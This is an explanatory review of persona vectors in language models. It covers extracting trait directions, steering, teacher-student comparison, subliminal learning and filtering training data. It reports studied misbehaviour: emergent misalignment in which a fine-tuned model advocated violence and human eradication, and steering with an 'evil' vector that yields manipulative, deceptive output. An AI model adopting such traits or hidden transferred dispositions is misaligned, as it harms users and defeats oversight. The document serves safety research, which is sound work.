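# Persona vectors and the comparison of teacher and student models in activation space

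## Activations, traits and models trained on other models' text

A persona vector is a direction in a language model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy, evil or optimism. Researchers compute it by taking the model's average activations when it shows the trait and subtracting its average activations when it does not. They can use the vector to measure how strongly the trait is present, to strengthen or weaken it, and to check whether further training has changed it. This check matters most when the training text comes from another language model, because a model can learn things from such text beyond its subject matter.

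### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, passes the list through a stack of layers, and converts the final list for the latest token into probabilities for the next one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the list after a layer as the sum of the list before it, the output of an attention block (which brings in information from earlier tokens), and the output of a feed-forward block (which works on the current token alone). This running sum is the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token, and researchers usually read it from the residual stream.

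*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 48 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide. A 200-token answer therefore produces 9,600 activations, each a list of 5,120 numbers, for a total of about 49 million numbers. To make this data usable, researchers typically pick one layer and average its activations over the tokens of the answer. The result is a single list of 5,120 numbers, which they treat as a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions.

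### Projection and cosine similarity

A model with two-dimensional activations is enough to illustrate the two measurements used most in this space. Suppose its mean activation is (4, 5) when it flatters the user and (1, 1) when it does not. The persona vector for flattery is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5.

The projection of an activation onto the persona vector measures how far the activation extends in that vector's direction. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the length of the persona vector. For the activation (2, 6) and the persona vector (3, 4), this gives (6 + 24) / 5 = 6. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the activation, so it depends only on the angle between the two. Here it is 6 / 6.32 = 0.95. It ranges from -1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for identical ones.

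Both measurements also apply to changes. Say that training moves the model's mean activation in one of three ways:

| Change in mean activation | Length of the change | Projection on (3, 4) | Cosine similarity with (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| (6, 0) | 6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, -3) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The change (0.3, 0.4) points exactly along the persona vector but is tiny. The change (6, 0) moves the model about seven times as far towards flattery, but moves it even further in a direction unrelated to flattery. The change (4, -3) is large but leaves the flattery score the same. Readers therefore need both the projection, to tell a faint change from a strong one, and the cosine similarity, to tell a targeted change from the side effect of a large general one.

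Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions nearly always have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.2 is far from chance. But exceeding chance is easy, because real activations do not spread evenly in all directions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, cites a cosine similarity of -0.843 between the trait vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary".

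### Fine-tuning and steering

Fine-tuning trains a model further on new text, which changes its weights, the numbers it learned in earlier training. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula, in which a weight matrix W₀ becomes W₀ + (α/r)BA, where B and A are thin matrices, the rank r is their narrow dimension, and α sets the size of the update. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 26.2 million numbers and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 81,920. Steering adds a multiple of some direction to the model's activations while it generates text. It leaves the weights unchanged, and the effect ends when the adding stops. In Lambert's illustration with a vector for "evil", a multiple of 0.5 gives slightly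 less ethical advice, 1.5 gives suggestions of manipulation and deception, and 2.5 gives extreme content delivered with apparent enthusiasm.

A probe is a direction used to read a trait from activations without changing them. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the best probes with the best steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the plain difference of means than the best probes were. A vector that detects sycophancy reliably may therefore steer it poorly, so the two abilities need separate tests.

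### The teacher, the student and the reference model

Suppose a developer has one model, the teacher, write ten thousand short stories about AI characters, and then fine-tunes a second model, the student, on them. The reference model is the student before this fine-tuning. Suppose also that the teacher tends to flatter, because of its system prompt (the standing instruction it receives before any user's message) or its earlier training. Did the student become more prone to flattery, and can the developer tell from the two models' activations?

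Developers do train on such stories. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic lists model-written fiction about AIs behaving admirably among the training documents that worked surprisingly well against agentic misalignment, which is harmful conduct by a model acting on its own. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar approach much earlier in training, using a mix of 5,219 pieces of public-domain fiction with well-behaved AI systems written into them, about 881 million tokens in all. This mix helped clearly less than synthetic documents about specific high-stakes behaviours.

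The stories could change the student in two ways. First, the student could pick up the characters' behavior. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when an AI assistant was fine-tuned on short synthetic stories in which a human character helping another turned harmful after an insult, the assistant came to do the same. Second, the teacher's own habits might leave traces that affect the student, even in stories where nobody flatters anybody. Comparing the student only with the reference model cannot separate these two effects. The developer also needs stories from a matched control teacher, which lacks the trait but writes the same kind of text from the same prompts.

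### How closely the two models are related

How hard the comparison is depends mostly on the ancestry of the two models.

Teacher and student models are easiest to compare when they start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup. The teacher is the reference model with a system prompt that gives it a trait, and the student is the same reference model after fine-tuning. Each activation coordinate starts with the same role in both models, so the cosine similarity between a direction from one and a direction from the other can be computed directly.

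Related checkpoints are versions of a model saved at different points in its training, or versions that branched off from a common ancestor. Their activation coordinates may have drifted apart during training, so any drift has to be measured. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) report an encouraging result in *The Assistant Axis*. They computed activation directions for 275 roles, such as "editor" and "jester", and looked for the main axes along which the roles differ. For Gemma 2 27B, they ran the same role-playing text through the base version and the version trained to follow instructions, and the resulting axes were nearly identical.

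Raw coordinates can't be meaningfully compared between models from different families. The models may differ in width, and a list of 4,096 numbers has no dot product, and so no cosine, with a list of 5,120. Even when the widths match, the axes are arbitrary. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing models, relies on a theorem that one can rotate the activations between a transformer's blocks, adjust the weights to compensate, and get exactly the same outputs. In the two-dimensional model above, a quarter turn sends the persona vector (3, 4) to (-4, 3). The rotated model gives the same answers to every prompt, and so flatters exactly as much, but the cosine similarity between the two persona vectors is 0.

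Training seems to produce such rotations in practice. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model, trained from different random starting weights. The rotation that best matched one copy's activations to another's was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. A dictionary of features learned on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess, but a single fitted rotation restored nearly all of its original accuracy. All nine copies had the same architecture, so sharing an architecture does not make up for different starting weights. These models are very small, though, and McCann leaves open whether the result holds above 10 billion parameters.

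Two findings complicate this. Anthropic researchers found that some coordinates of the residual stream stand out in practice, although theory predicts that they shouldn't. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each coordinate separately. A model's axes are therefore not fully arbitrary, but this gives no reason to expect coordinate 17 in one model to match coordinate 17 in another. The second finding is harder to explain. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) swapped safety directions between Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, two models of the same width. Both models became safer with the other's direction, and the 14B model gained more from the borrowed direction than from its own. The paper leaves the cause open. The result is a reason to test a transfer before ruling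 it out, and models of different sizes within one family may be an intermediate case.

Activation scale also differs between model families. Sadeghi and Becker found that the per-dimension variance of activations among texts of the same class was about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. A projection of 5 would be enormous in the Llama model but indistinguishable from ordinary variation in the Gemma model. Any comparison across families therefore has to use a map fitted between the two spaces, or compare each model only with its own earlier state, in its own units.

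### Subliminal learning and emergent misalignment

Two findings explain why anyone would look inside the student and not just read the stories.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from text that has no visible connection with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, as described by Nief and colleagues, experimenters give the teacher a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every completion that contains anything but numbers. A student fine-tuned on the rest can still start to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) restates the condition for this effect, which was that the teacher and student share a base model.

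That condition has since turned out to be a matter of degree. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) transferred preferences between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, but the effects were much smaller. Among the Pythia students that beat every control, the median gain in the probability of the target animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data. Blank and colleagues trace the same-model effect to a direction in activation space that the student learns from the teacher's output. In the story example, a filter could remove every flattering sentence and the student might still learn to flatter, especially if the two models started out the same.

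Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on narrow data that is visibly harmful or wrong. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then answered questions unrelated to programming by suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and advocating human eradication. Nadaf puts the training set at 6,000 examples and stresses the control, in which most of the effect vanished when the same vulnerable code appeared as material for a security course. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that other groups have since produced the effect with bad advice in many domains and across model families, and describes the cause as still contested. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona already latent in the model, which would make emergent misalignment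 a natural target for persona vectors.

Behavioural scores for emergent misalignment also depend on the choice of questions and the scoring method. Betley and colleagues counted misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Domingues and colleagues note that rates also change when the same answers are scored with a different judge model or threshold. Activations offer a second, graded measurement that needs no judge when it is taken. Behavioural tests are still necessary, because movement along a "sycophancy" direction means little until someone has shown that sycophantic behaviour changes with it.

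### Where persona vectors came from

The idea that a concept can be represented as a direction is older than today's language models. Lambert traces it to Word2vec, a method for turning words into lists of numbers, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Later work applied the idea to the activations of language models by contrasting text that shows a concept with text that does not. Sadeghi and Becker list a method by Turner and colleagues that uses a single pair of prompts, one by Zou and colleagues that takes the main axis of many differences, and one by Rimsky and colleagues that subtracts one average from another. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) recounts how researchers used such methods to find directions for sentiment, refusal and sycophancy.

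Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in July 2025. They still took the difference between average activations, but automated the other steps, so the method needs only a trait's name and a short description to start. Before fine-tuning, they could also use a vector to flag training samples likely to push a model towards a trait. Adding the vector during fine-tuning could keep the model from learning the trait.

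## Extracting a persona vector and testing it

A persona vector is the difference between the average activations for two sets of answers, so it includes everything that separates the two sets. If a model's flattering answers are also longer or more theatrical than its plain ones, the vector represents length and theatricality as well as flattery. Most of the work is therefore in preparing the answers, since the arithmetic is short.

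Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) give a complete method, adapted from Chen and colleagues, in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour from OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training.

### Writing the prompts and filtering the answers

Extracting a persona vector starts with a written definition of the trait. For sycophancy, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used roughly "saying what the listener wants to hear instead of what is true". The wording matters because a trait can take several forms. When they sorted the model's sycophantic answers into emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of a false premise, emotional validation was rare at every checkpoint. A vector built from these sycophantic answers could miss a student that had learned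 to soothe people but not to agree with them.

The experimenter then writes pairs of opposed instructions, one asking for the trait and one for its opposite, and a set of neutral questions that can be answered either way. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combined each of 20 questions with 5 phrasings of the instruction, which makes 100 prompts per persona. According to *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), the original pipeline also used 20 questions and 5 instruction pairs, which makes 200 samples because each question runs under both instructions in a pair.

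In a chat model, the instruction goes into the system prompt. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues wrote third-person descriptions instead. A paragraph introduces a man named Alex, who drops every opinion as soon as he senses disagreement. The model then completes an unfinished sentence about Alex, such as one in which someone asks him whether a friend's business plan is as good as the friend thinks. For the evil persona, they also tried short dialogues and short stories. Of the generated pairs, 72% were usable with descriptions, 28% with stories and 14% with dialogues.

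Next, a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and separately for coherence, and the experimenters kept only answers that scored above 50 on both. Human raters agreed with the judge in about 91% of comparisons. However, each comparison paired an answer the judge had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70, so this agreement is little evidence of how reliable the judge is near the cut-off.

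Filtering can also leave the two sets with different mixes of topics. Suppose the remaining flattering answers are mostly about business plans, while the honest ones cover all 20 questions. The vector would then partly encode the topic of business. Dropping both answers in a pair whenever one fails the filter avoids this.

### Computing the vector

For a chosen layer, the persona vector is

v = (1/n⁺) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/n⁻) Σ h(x⁻)

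where x⁺ runs over the n⁺ answers that show the trait, x⁻ runs over the n⁻ answers that don't, and h(x) is the mean residual-stream activation over the tokens of answer x. Each answer counts equally, whatever its length.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) instead uses the activation at the last position of the prompt, before the model has written anything. This takes less compute and doesn't depend on the wording of any particular answer. But the two prompts differ only in the instruction, so the vector may represent being told to flatter more than flattery itself. Averaging over response tokens reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the instruction is still in the model's context while it answers. An experimenter can check for this by running the finished answers through the model again without the instruction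 and recomputing the vector.

Extracting a persona vector also requires choosing a layer. Izawa and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues searched every fourth layer and settled on layer 20 for most traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When Izawa and colleagues compared persona vectors from neighbouring layers, the direction changed gradually at first, turned sharply at one attention block (layer 20 in the Qwen model, layer 14 in the Llama model), and then stayed nearly constant to the last layer. Vectors from before and after the turn therefore point in clearly different directions, even in the same model. Larger models may have more than one such turn, as Gemma-3-12b-it did.

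### Testing the vector by steering

If the vector has something to do with flattery, adding it to the activations should make the model flatter more. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steer with

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here v/‖v‖ is the persona vector rescaled to length 1, μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and c sets the strength. With c = 0.5, their usual value for OLMo, the push is half as long as a typical activation. Others add a multiple of the raw vector. If a typical activation has length 100 and the raw vector has length 10, then 2.5 times the raw vector is a push of 25, while c = 0.5 is a push of 50. Raw vectors differ in length between traits, layers and models, so the same multiple can give pushes of different sizes. Rescaling makes strengths comparable, which is why Moskvoretskii and colleagues adopted it for checkpoints whose activations differ widely in size.

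The test uses questions that played no part in the extraction. They used 20 neutral questions with 10 answers each, and measured the effect as the mean trait score with steering minus the mean without it. For the evil vector in OLMo-3-7B, built and tested with character descriptions, steering raised the score by 11.2 points from a baseline of 1.5. The results varied widely across answers, with a standard deviation of 26.5 points. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found similar variation with seven types of extraction prompt. All seven worked on average and none was clearly best, but steering often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual samples.

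Strong steering also makes the model's output incoherent, which common benchmarks can fail to detect. In Izawa and colleagues' experiments, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5% for five of six traits, even at strengths where the model's answers no longer made sense. Coherence therefore has to be measured alongside the trait. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) chose the layer and strength that gave the highest trait score while keeping average coherence at 75 or above.

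### An audit of 53 traits

Most studies test a handful of traits, usually ones that steer well. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) ran the procedure on 53 traits in two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They steered with raw vectors at multiples from 0 to 2.5, then sorted the traits into three classes based on the trait score without steering and the average gain at maximum strength across the layers they tried.

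- A natural trait scores at least 70 without steering and gains at most 10 points.
- A steerable trait scores below 70 and gains at least 10, with scores rising as the push gets stronger in at least one layer.
- An intractable trait scores below 70 and gains at most 10, or yields no usable set of positive answers.

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
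|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician (e.g. empathy, premature reassurance) | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| Generic (e.g. sycophancy, sarcasm) | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, and "evil" apart |
| Elementary teaching (e.g. patience, playfulness) | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic (e.g. resourcefulness, goal orientation) | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |
| All | 53 | 28 / 24 / 1 | 18 / 29 / 5, and "evil" apart |

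The natural traits are mostly ones that developers train assistants to have. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked 7 of the 17 clinician traits as desirable, and all six natural clinician traits were among those seven. Steering worked best on exaggerated or unwelcome behaviour. Hyperbole rose the most in both models, by 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in gpt-oss-20b, and sycophancy rose by 33 in gpt-oss-20b. This is good news for the developer worried about a flattering teacher, because flattery has room to increase.

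The classes are coarse, and moving the gain threshold to 5 or 15 changes the label of up to 10 traits per model. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b, with a baseline of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3, fits none of the definitions as written, but Zeng and colleagues counted it as steerable. Averaging over layers also penalises traits that respond at only one layer. A gain of 40 points at one layer and none at four others averages to 8, which is below the threshold. Because the vectors were raw, their lengths may explain some of the differences between traits. gpt-oss-20b also served as the judge, including for its own answers. Its scores followed the same pattern as GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits in a third model, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a bias towards its own writing.

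The full procedure took nearly ten hours per trait on one GPU for Qwen3-8B. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tried predicting the class from the unsteered score alone, and matched the full result for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Part of that agreement is expected because the unsteered score also helps define the classes. The score is still a quick way to check, before extracting a vector, whether steering has room to change the trait's score.

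### Traits at the ceiling and answers the model won't give

Suppose the reference model already scores 95 out of 100 for empathy. Training can raise its score by at most 5 points, so a student of a very empathetic teacher and a student of an ordinary one will look alike in a behavioural test. Their activations can still differ, because a projection has no upper limit. But nobody can confirm that a higher projection means more empathy, because the behaviour that would confirm it no longer changes.

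The ceiling also affects extraction. A model told to be empathetic answers much as it would have anyway, so the contrast comes almost entirely from the answers it gives when told to be cold. The resulting vector may therefore describe induced coldness better than it describes empathy. The sensible test is to steer against the vector and see whether empathy falls, which Zeng and colleagues did not do systematically. Steering towards a trait can even reduce it. Humour was already natural in gpt-oss-20b, and steering towards it lowered the humour score by 27 points.

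Refusals can also make extraction impossible. When the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, gpt-oss-20b produced no evil answers. The positive set was empty, so the first average in the formula was undefined and there was no vector. A vector from a related checkpoint that does produce such answers can sometimes be a substitute. Reporting a score of zero would be wrong, because without a vector the trait was never measured.

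A model that resists steering towards a trait might still learn it from a teacher during training. Lambert notes that fine-tuning on personality-specific data changes a model's character more effectively than steering does, and that the methods can instil bad traits as well as good ones.

### Style, task and neighbouring traits

A vector can pass the steering test and still measure something other than the trait it was named after.

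If a persona vector captures something other than its intended trait, that is most likely style. Izawa and colleagues traced persona vectors to attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. In each of their two main models, the same three heads contributed most to all six traits, which ranged from evil and hallucination to humour and passion. Switching off the top heads in the most influential layers of the Qwen model sharply reduced how well it adopted the personas, with little effect on its coherence or general knowledge. So vectors for different traits may share a component that means something like "answer in a marked style". Izawa and colleagues don't think style fully accounts for harmful traits. When they amplified those traits through the heads alone, knowledge and instruction-following sometimes suffered more than under ordinary steering, which suggests that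 other circuits are also involved.

Vectors can also work less well on tasks unlike the one they were extracted from. Subbiah and colleagues extracted vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as formal tone, rhyme and emojis, using short general questions like how to improve one's public speaking. They then used the vectors to steer two models as they wrote summaries and emails. Many vectors lost much of their effect, more often in summaries than in emails. Second-person narration and the use of headers transferred poorly in both models, whereas the vector for tweet style had a stronger effect than on the original questions. Some of these differences may come from the scoring, because the original questions and the writing tasks had different judges and scales. Even so, a flattery vector extracted from advice questions needs to be tested again before anyone uses it on short stories.

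Related traits also overlap. In OLMo-3-7B, the evil and impolite vectors changed in parallel during training, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest the two representations may be intertwined. A student that has only become ruder could therefore score higher on evil. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of their generic traits and found that geometry alone doesn't predict how two traits interact. The average cosine similarity was 0.24 for pairs in which both traits weakened and 0.13 for pairs in which both survived.

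### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues also computed a direction that many personas share, which they called the Assistant Axis. They averaged each model's activations when it answered as its ordinary self, then subtracted the mean of the directions for the 275 roles described earlier. The axis has the model's default character at one end and all other characters at the other. At the middle layer of all three models they studied, its cosine similarity with the main axis along which the roles differ was above 0.71.

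Pushing a model along the axis clearly changes its behaviour. When Qwen 3 32B was given the role of an economist and pushed away from the Assistant end, it stopped introducing itself as a language model and said it was born in São Paulo. The models gave fewer harmful answers to prompts that tried to draw them into a harmful persona when pushed towards the Assistant end.

This axis is easy to mistake for a single trait, because a standard extraction compares a model playing a part with one responding mostly as the Assistant, and the difference between them includes playing a part. When Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the main axis again had Assistant-like traits at one end (conscientious, methodical, calm) and traits that developers discourage at the other (flippant, mercurial, bitter). A vector for any of the discouraged traits will therefore tend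 to point partly away from the Assistant. But a role can be far from the Assistant without being harmful. The roles "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from it, and only the demon role made the model much more likely to help with harmful requests.

Ordinary conversations also move models along the axis. Requests for coding help kept them near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures, philosophical questions about the model's own nature and requests to write in a particular authorial voice moved them away. Training a student on short stories with a strong voice might therefore shift it away from the Assistant, whoever wrote the stories, and raise its projection on "evil" or "flippant" as a side effect. An experimenter should also measure the shift along the Assistant Axis, then check how much of the trait shift remains after removing the Assistant Axis component from the persona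 vector. Both figures are worth reporting, because being unlike the Assistant may be a real part of a trait such as evil.

### Many vectors, one effect

Even perfect steering would not show that a vector is the model's own representation of the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove this for small pushes, where the effect of steering is approximately linear:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Here o is the list of scores the model assigns to every possible next token, α is the steering strength, and J is the matrix of sensitivities, whose entries are how much each score changes when each coordinate of the activation changes. Suppose the scores are insensitive to some direction n, so that Jn = 0. Then J(v + n) = Jv, so steering with v + n has the same effect as steering with v. The same is true for any multiple of n, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect and no behavioural test can distinguish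 them.

The two-dimensional model from earlier shows why this matters for measurement. Its flattery vector is (3, 4). If the later layers respond only to movement along that direction, adding the perpendicular vector (4, -3) has no effect. The sum of the two vectors, (7, 1), would then steer the model towards flattery exactly as much as (3, 4) does. But the activation (2, 6) has a projection of 6 on (3, 4) and only 2.8 on (7, 1), so two vectors with the same steering effect can give different measurements.

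Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For five traits, they compared the usual difference of means with the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine similarities between the two directions ranged from -0.54 to 0.32, yet answers steered with either one received similar trait scores, with gaps of about a quarter of a standard deviation or less.

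These experiments are less decisive than the proof. Two vectors can receive similar scores because neither has much effect, and the comparison gives only the gap between their scores, not the score without steering. The next-token scores also changed considerably when the experimenters added a random perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector. For truthfulness in the Qwen model, this extra vector moved the scores by 118 units, slightly more than the 113 units from steering itself. The outputs were clearly not identical, even if the trait classifiers rated them about the same.

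Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide stronger evidence that several directions can work. They extracted evil vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories, and the pairwise cosine similarities were below 0.5. Each vector raised evil scores in all three formats, although the dialogue vector's effect on stories was not statistically significant. The vectors also brought out different kinds of evil. For example, sadism became very rare in OLMo-3-7B under the dialogue vector.

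If two extraction formats applied to one unchanged model can give vectors with a cosine similarity below 0.5, then a similarity of 0.5 between a teacher's vector and a student's could be entirely due to different prompts. Both vectors therefore have to come from the same questions, instructions, filter, tokens and layer. This makes the comparison meaningful, although it doesn't guarantee that either vector is the true persona vector.

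### Checks before any comparison

Random directions are the basic control. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested two controls at the same layer and strength as the real vector. One was a random direction. The other was the difference of means recomputed from the same filtered answers after randomly swapping the "trait" and "no trait" labels. Across four traits and five checkpoints, the real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times as large as the controls. The shuffled control is the harder test for a measurement because it is built from real activations and so tends to follow the directions in which they naturally vary. Zeng and colleagues ran neither control, so their gains may include some effects that adding any vector of that size would produce.

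A developer who wants to compare a teacher and a student should run the following checks on the reference model first:

1. On new questions, steering with the vector raises the trait score clearly more than random and shuffled vectors do, and the answers stay coherent. If the developer used some questions to choose the layer and strength, the final test needs others.
2. The projection separates new answers that show the trait from new answers that don't, with no instruction in the context. This needs its own test because the best direction for steering is often not the best one for reading.
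3. Two vectors extracted from separate halves of the questions point nearly the same way. Changing the judge should make little difference: when Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with a DeepSeek model, the old and new vectors for each trait had cosine similarities of at least 0.93.
4. The vector works on the kind of text the comparison will use, such as stories.
5. The projection responds more to its own trait than to neighbouring traits, general style or movement along the Assistant Axis.
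6. The unsteered trait score leaves room to move in the direction the developer expects.

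## Finding the training samples likely to induce a trait

Once a persona vector has passed its checks on the reference model, a developer can use it before training begins to look for the samples most likely to push the student towards the trait. In the story example, the developer wants to know which of the teacher's ten thousand stories would make the student flatter people more.

### Plain projection and projection difference

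A training sample consists of a prompt x and a response y. The reference model reads both, and the developer averages its activations over the response tokens, at the layer the persona vector came from. Write a(x, y) for that average and v̂ for the persona vector rescaled to length 1. The simpler score is

plain projection = v̂ · a(x, y)

The other score also uses y′, the response the reference model itself writes to the same prompt:

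projection difference = v̂ · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

In a model with three-dimensional activations, the flattery direction might be (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. A training response at (2, 3, 1) then has a plain projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. If the model's own response to that prompt is at (1, 1, 1), which scores 1.4, the projection difference is 2.2, and training on the sample should make the model flatter more. Another training response might also score 3.6, but to a prompt that asks for a wedding toast, for which the model's own response scores 3.5. The difference is only 0.1, so this sample would teach the model almost no new flattery, even though plain projection ranks the two samples equally.

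Subtracting the model's own response also removes much of the prompt's effect. If a prompt asks for a story, the reference model writes a story too, so the genre largely cancels out. Generating y′ takes extra computation, and it adds some noise because y′ is one random draw from many possible responses. Documents without prompts, such as web pages, have no y′.

The activations for each sample come from the reference model, even when the teacher's are available, because the reference model is what training will change. Its own responses are the baseline, and the persona vector has to be in its activation space. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence for this choice in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They estimated how much each sample of bad advice contributed to misalignment in several models, and filtering worked best when the estimates came from the model they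 then retrained. For career and educational advice, the sample rankings from different models sometimes correlated negatively, while separate training runs of one model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Their estimates came from gradients, so it is an inference that the result also applies to projections.

### The link to influence functions

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive projection difference from influence functions, an older method for tracing behaviour to training data. An influence function estimates how a behaviour φ would change if training gave the sample z slightly more weight:

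influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the training loss on z, or how the loss changes with each weight of the model. ∇φ is the gradient of φ, the measure of the behaviour. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Usually φ is the loss on a particular test answer, so the method tends to pick samples that share words with that answer. Kowal and colleagues replace φ with the activation along a persona vector v while the model processes a test text, and call the result Concept Influence. Four simplifications then lead to the two scores that take little compute.

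1. Replace H with the identity matrix. This ignores the curvature of the loss. The chain rule then turns the formula into −vᵀMg, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's activations on the training sample. The matrix M combines the effects of the weights on the activations for the test text and for the training text.
2. Replace M with the identity matrix as well. This leaves −vᵀg, and the test text drops out.
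3. Replace −g with a(x, y) − a(x, y′). The reasoning is that the loss is large where the training response differs from what the model would write, so lowering it should move the activations from the one towards the other. This gives projection difference.
4. Drop a(x, y′), which gives plain projection.

Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign after the first formula, but it belongs there, because training moves the weights against the gradient.

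The derivation is only a rough guide. The third step rests on a verbal argument with no bound on the error. The second step may matter most for emergent misalignment, since M is the only term that connects a change on the training text to a change on other text. Without M, using the score amounts to assuming that a change in the activations for a maths problem carries over in full to a question about revenge.

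### Filtering and retraining

To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on four datasets: extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to GSM8K school maths problems. Half the samples in each dataset were harmless. The researchers ranked the samples by their likely effect on evil or sycophancy, removed those at the top or bottom of the ranking, retrained the model, and had a judge model score its answers for the trait.

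Removing the highest-ranked samples generally lowered the trait score, and training on them alone raised it. The full insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 1%, but FAR.AI's summary of *Concept Influence* reports a score of around 10% for the most influential subset. A dataset with a low overall trait score can therefore contain a small subset that induces the trait much more strongly.

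Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all datasets and for both traits. The projection scores also did better than influence functions when the training topic was close to the test questions, as with the opinions and medical advice datasets for the evil trait. They did much worse when the training topic was far from the test questions. On GSM8K, plain projection sometimes failed to find the harmful samples at all. Projection difference did better than plain projection but was less reliable than the gradient methods. One would expect this kind of failure from dropping M.

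For sycophancy in the Qwen model, projection difference was the best of the four methods on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because the model was already slightly sycophantic, with a score of about 5%, so subtracting the projection of its own response identified the samples that would make it more sycophantic. Plain projection worked well for the Llama model. Neither method was best in every case, but projection difference looks like the better choice for a trait the reference model already shows.

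The projection scores are also much faster. These are the times for 1,000 samples of the opinions dataset:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Plain projection | 57 s |
| Projection difference | 142 s |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s |
| Influence functions | 1,161 s |

At these rates, ten thousand samples of similar length would take about 10 minutes with plain projection, 24 minutes with projection difference and more than three hours with either gradient method. The gradient times exclude the inverse Hessian, which takes a lot of computation and memory. Kowal and colleagues also took the test answers for the gradient methods from the fine-tuned model, so using the methods this way requires fine-tuning a model on the suspect data first.

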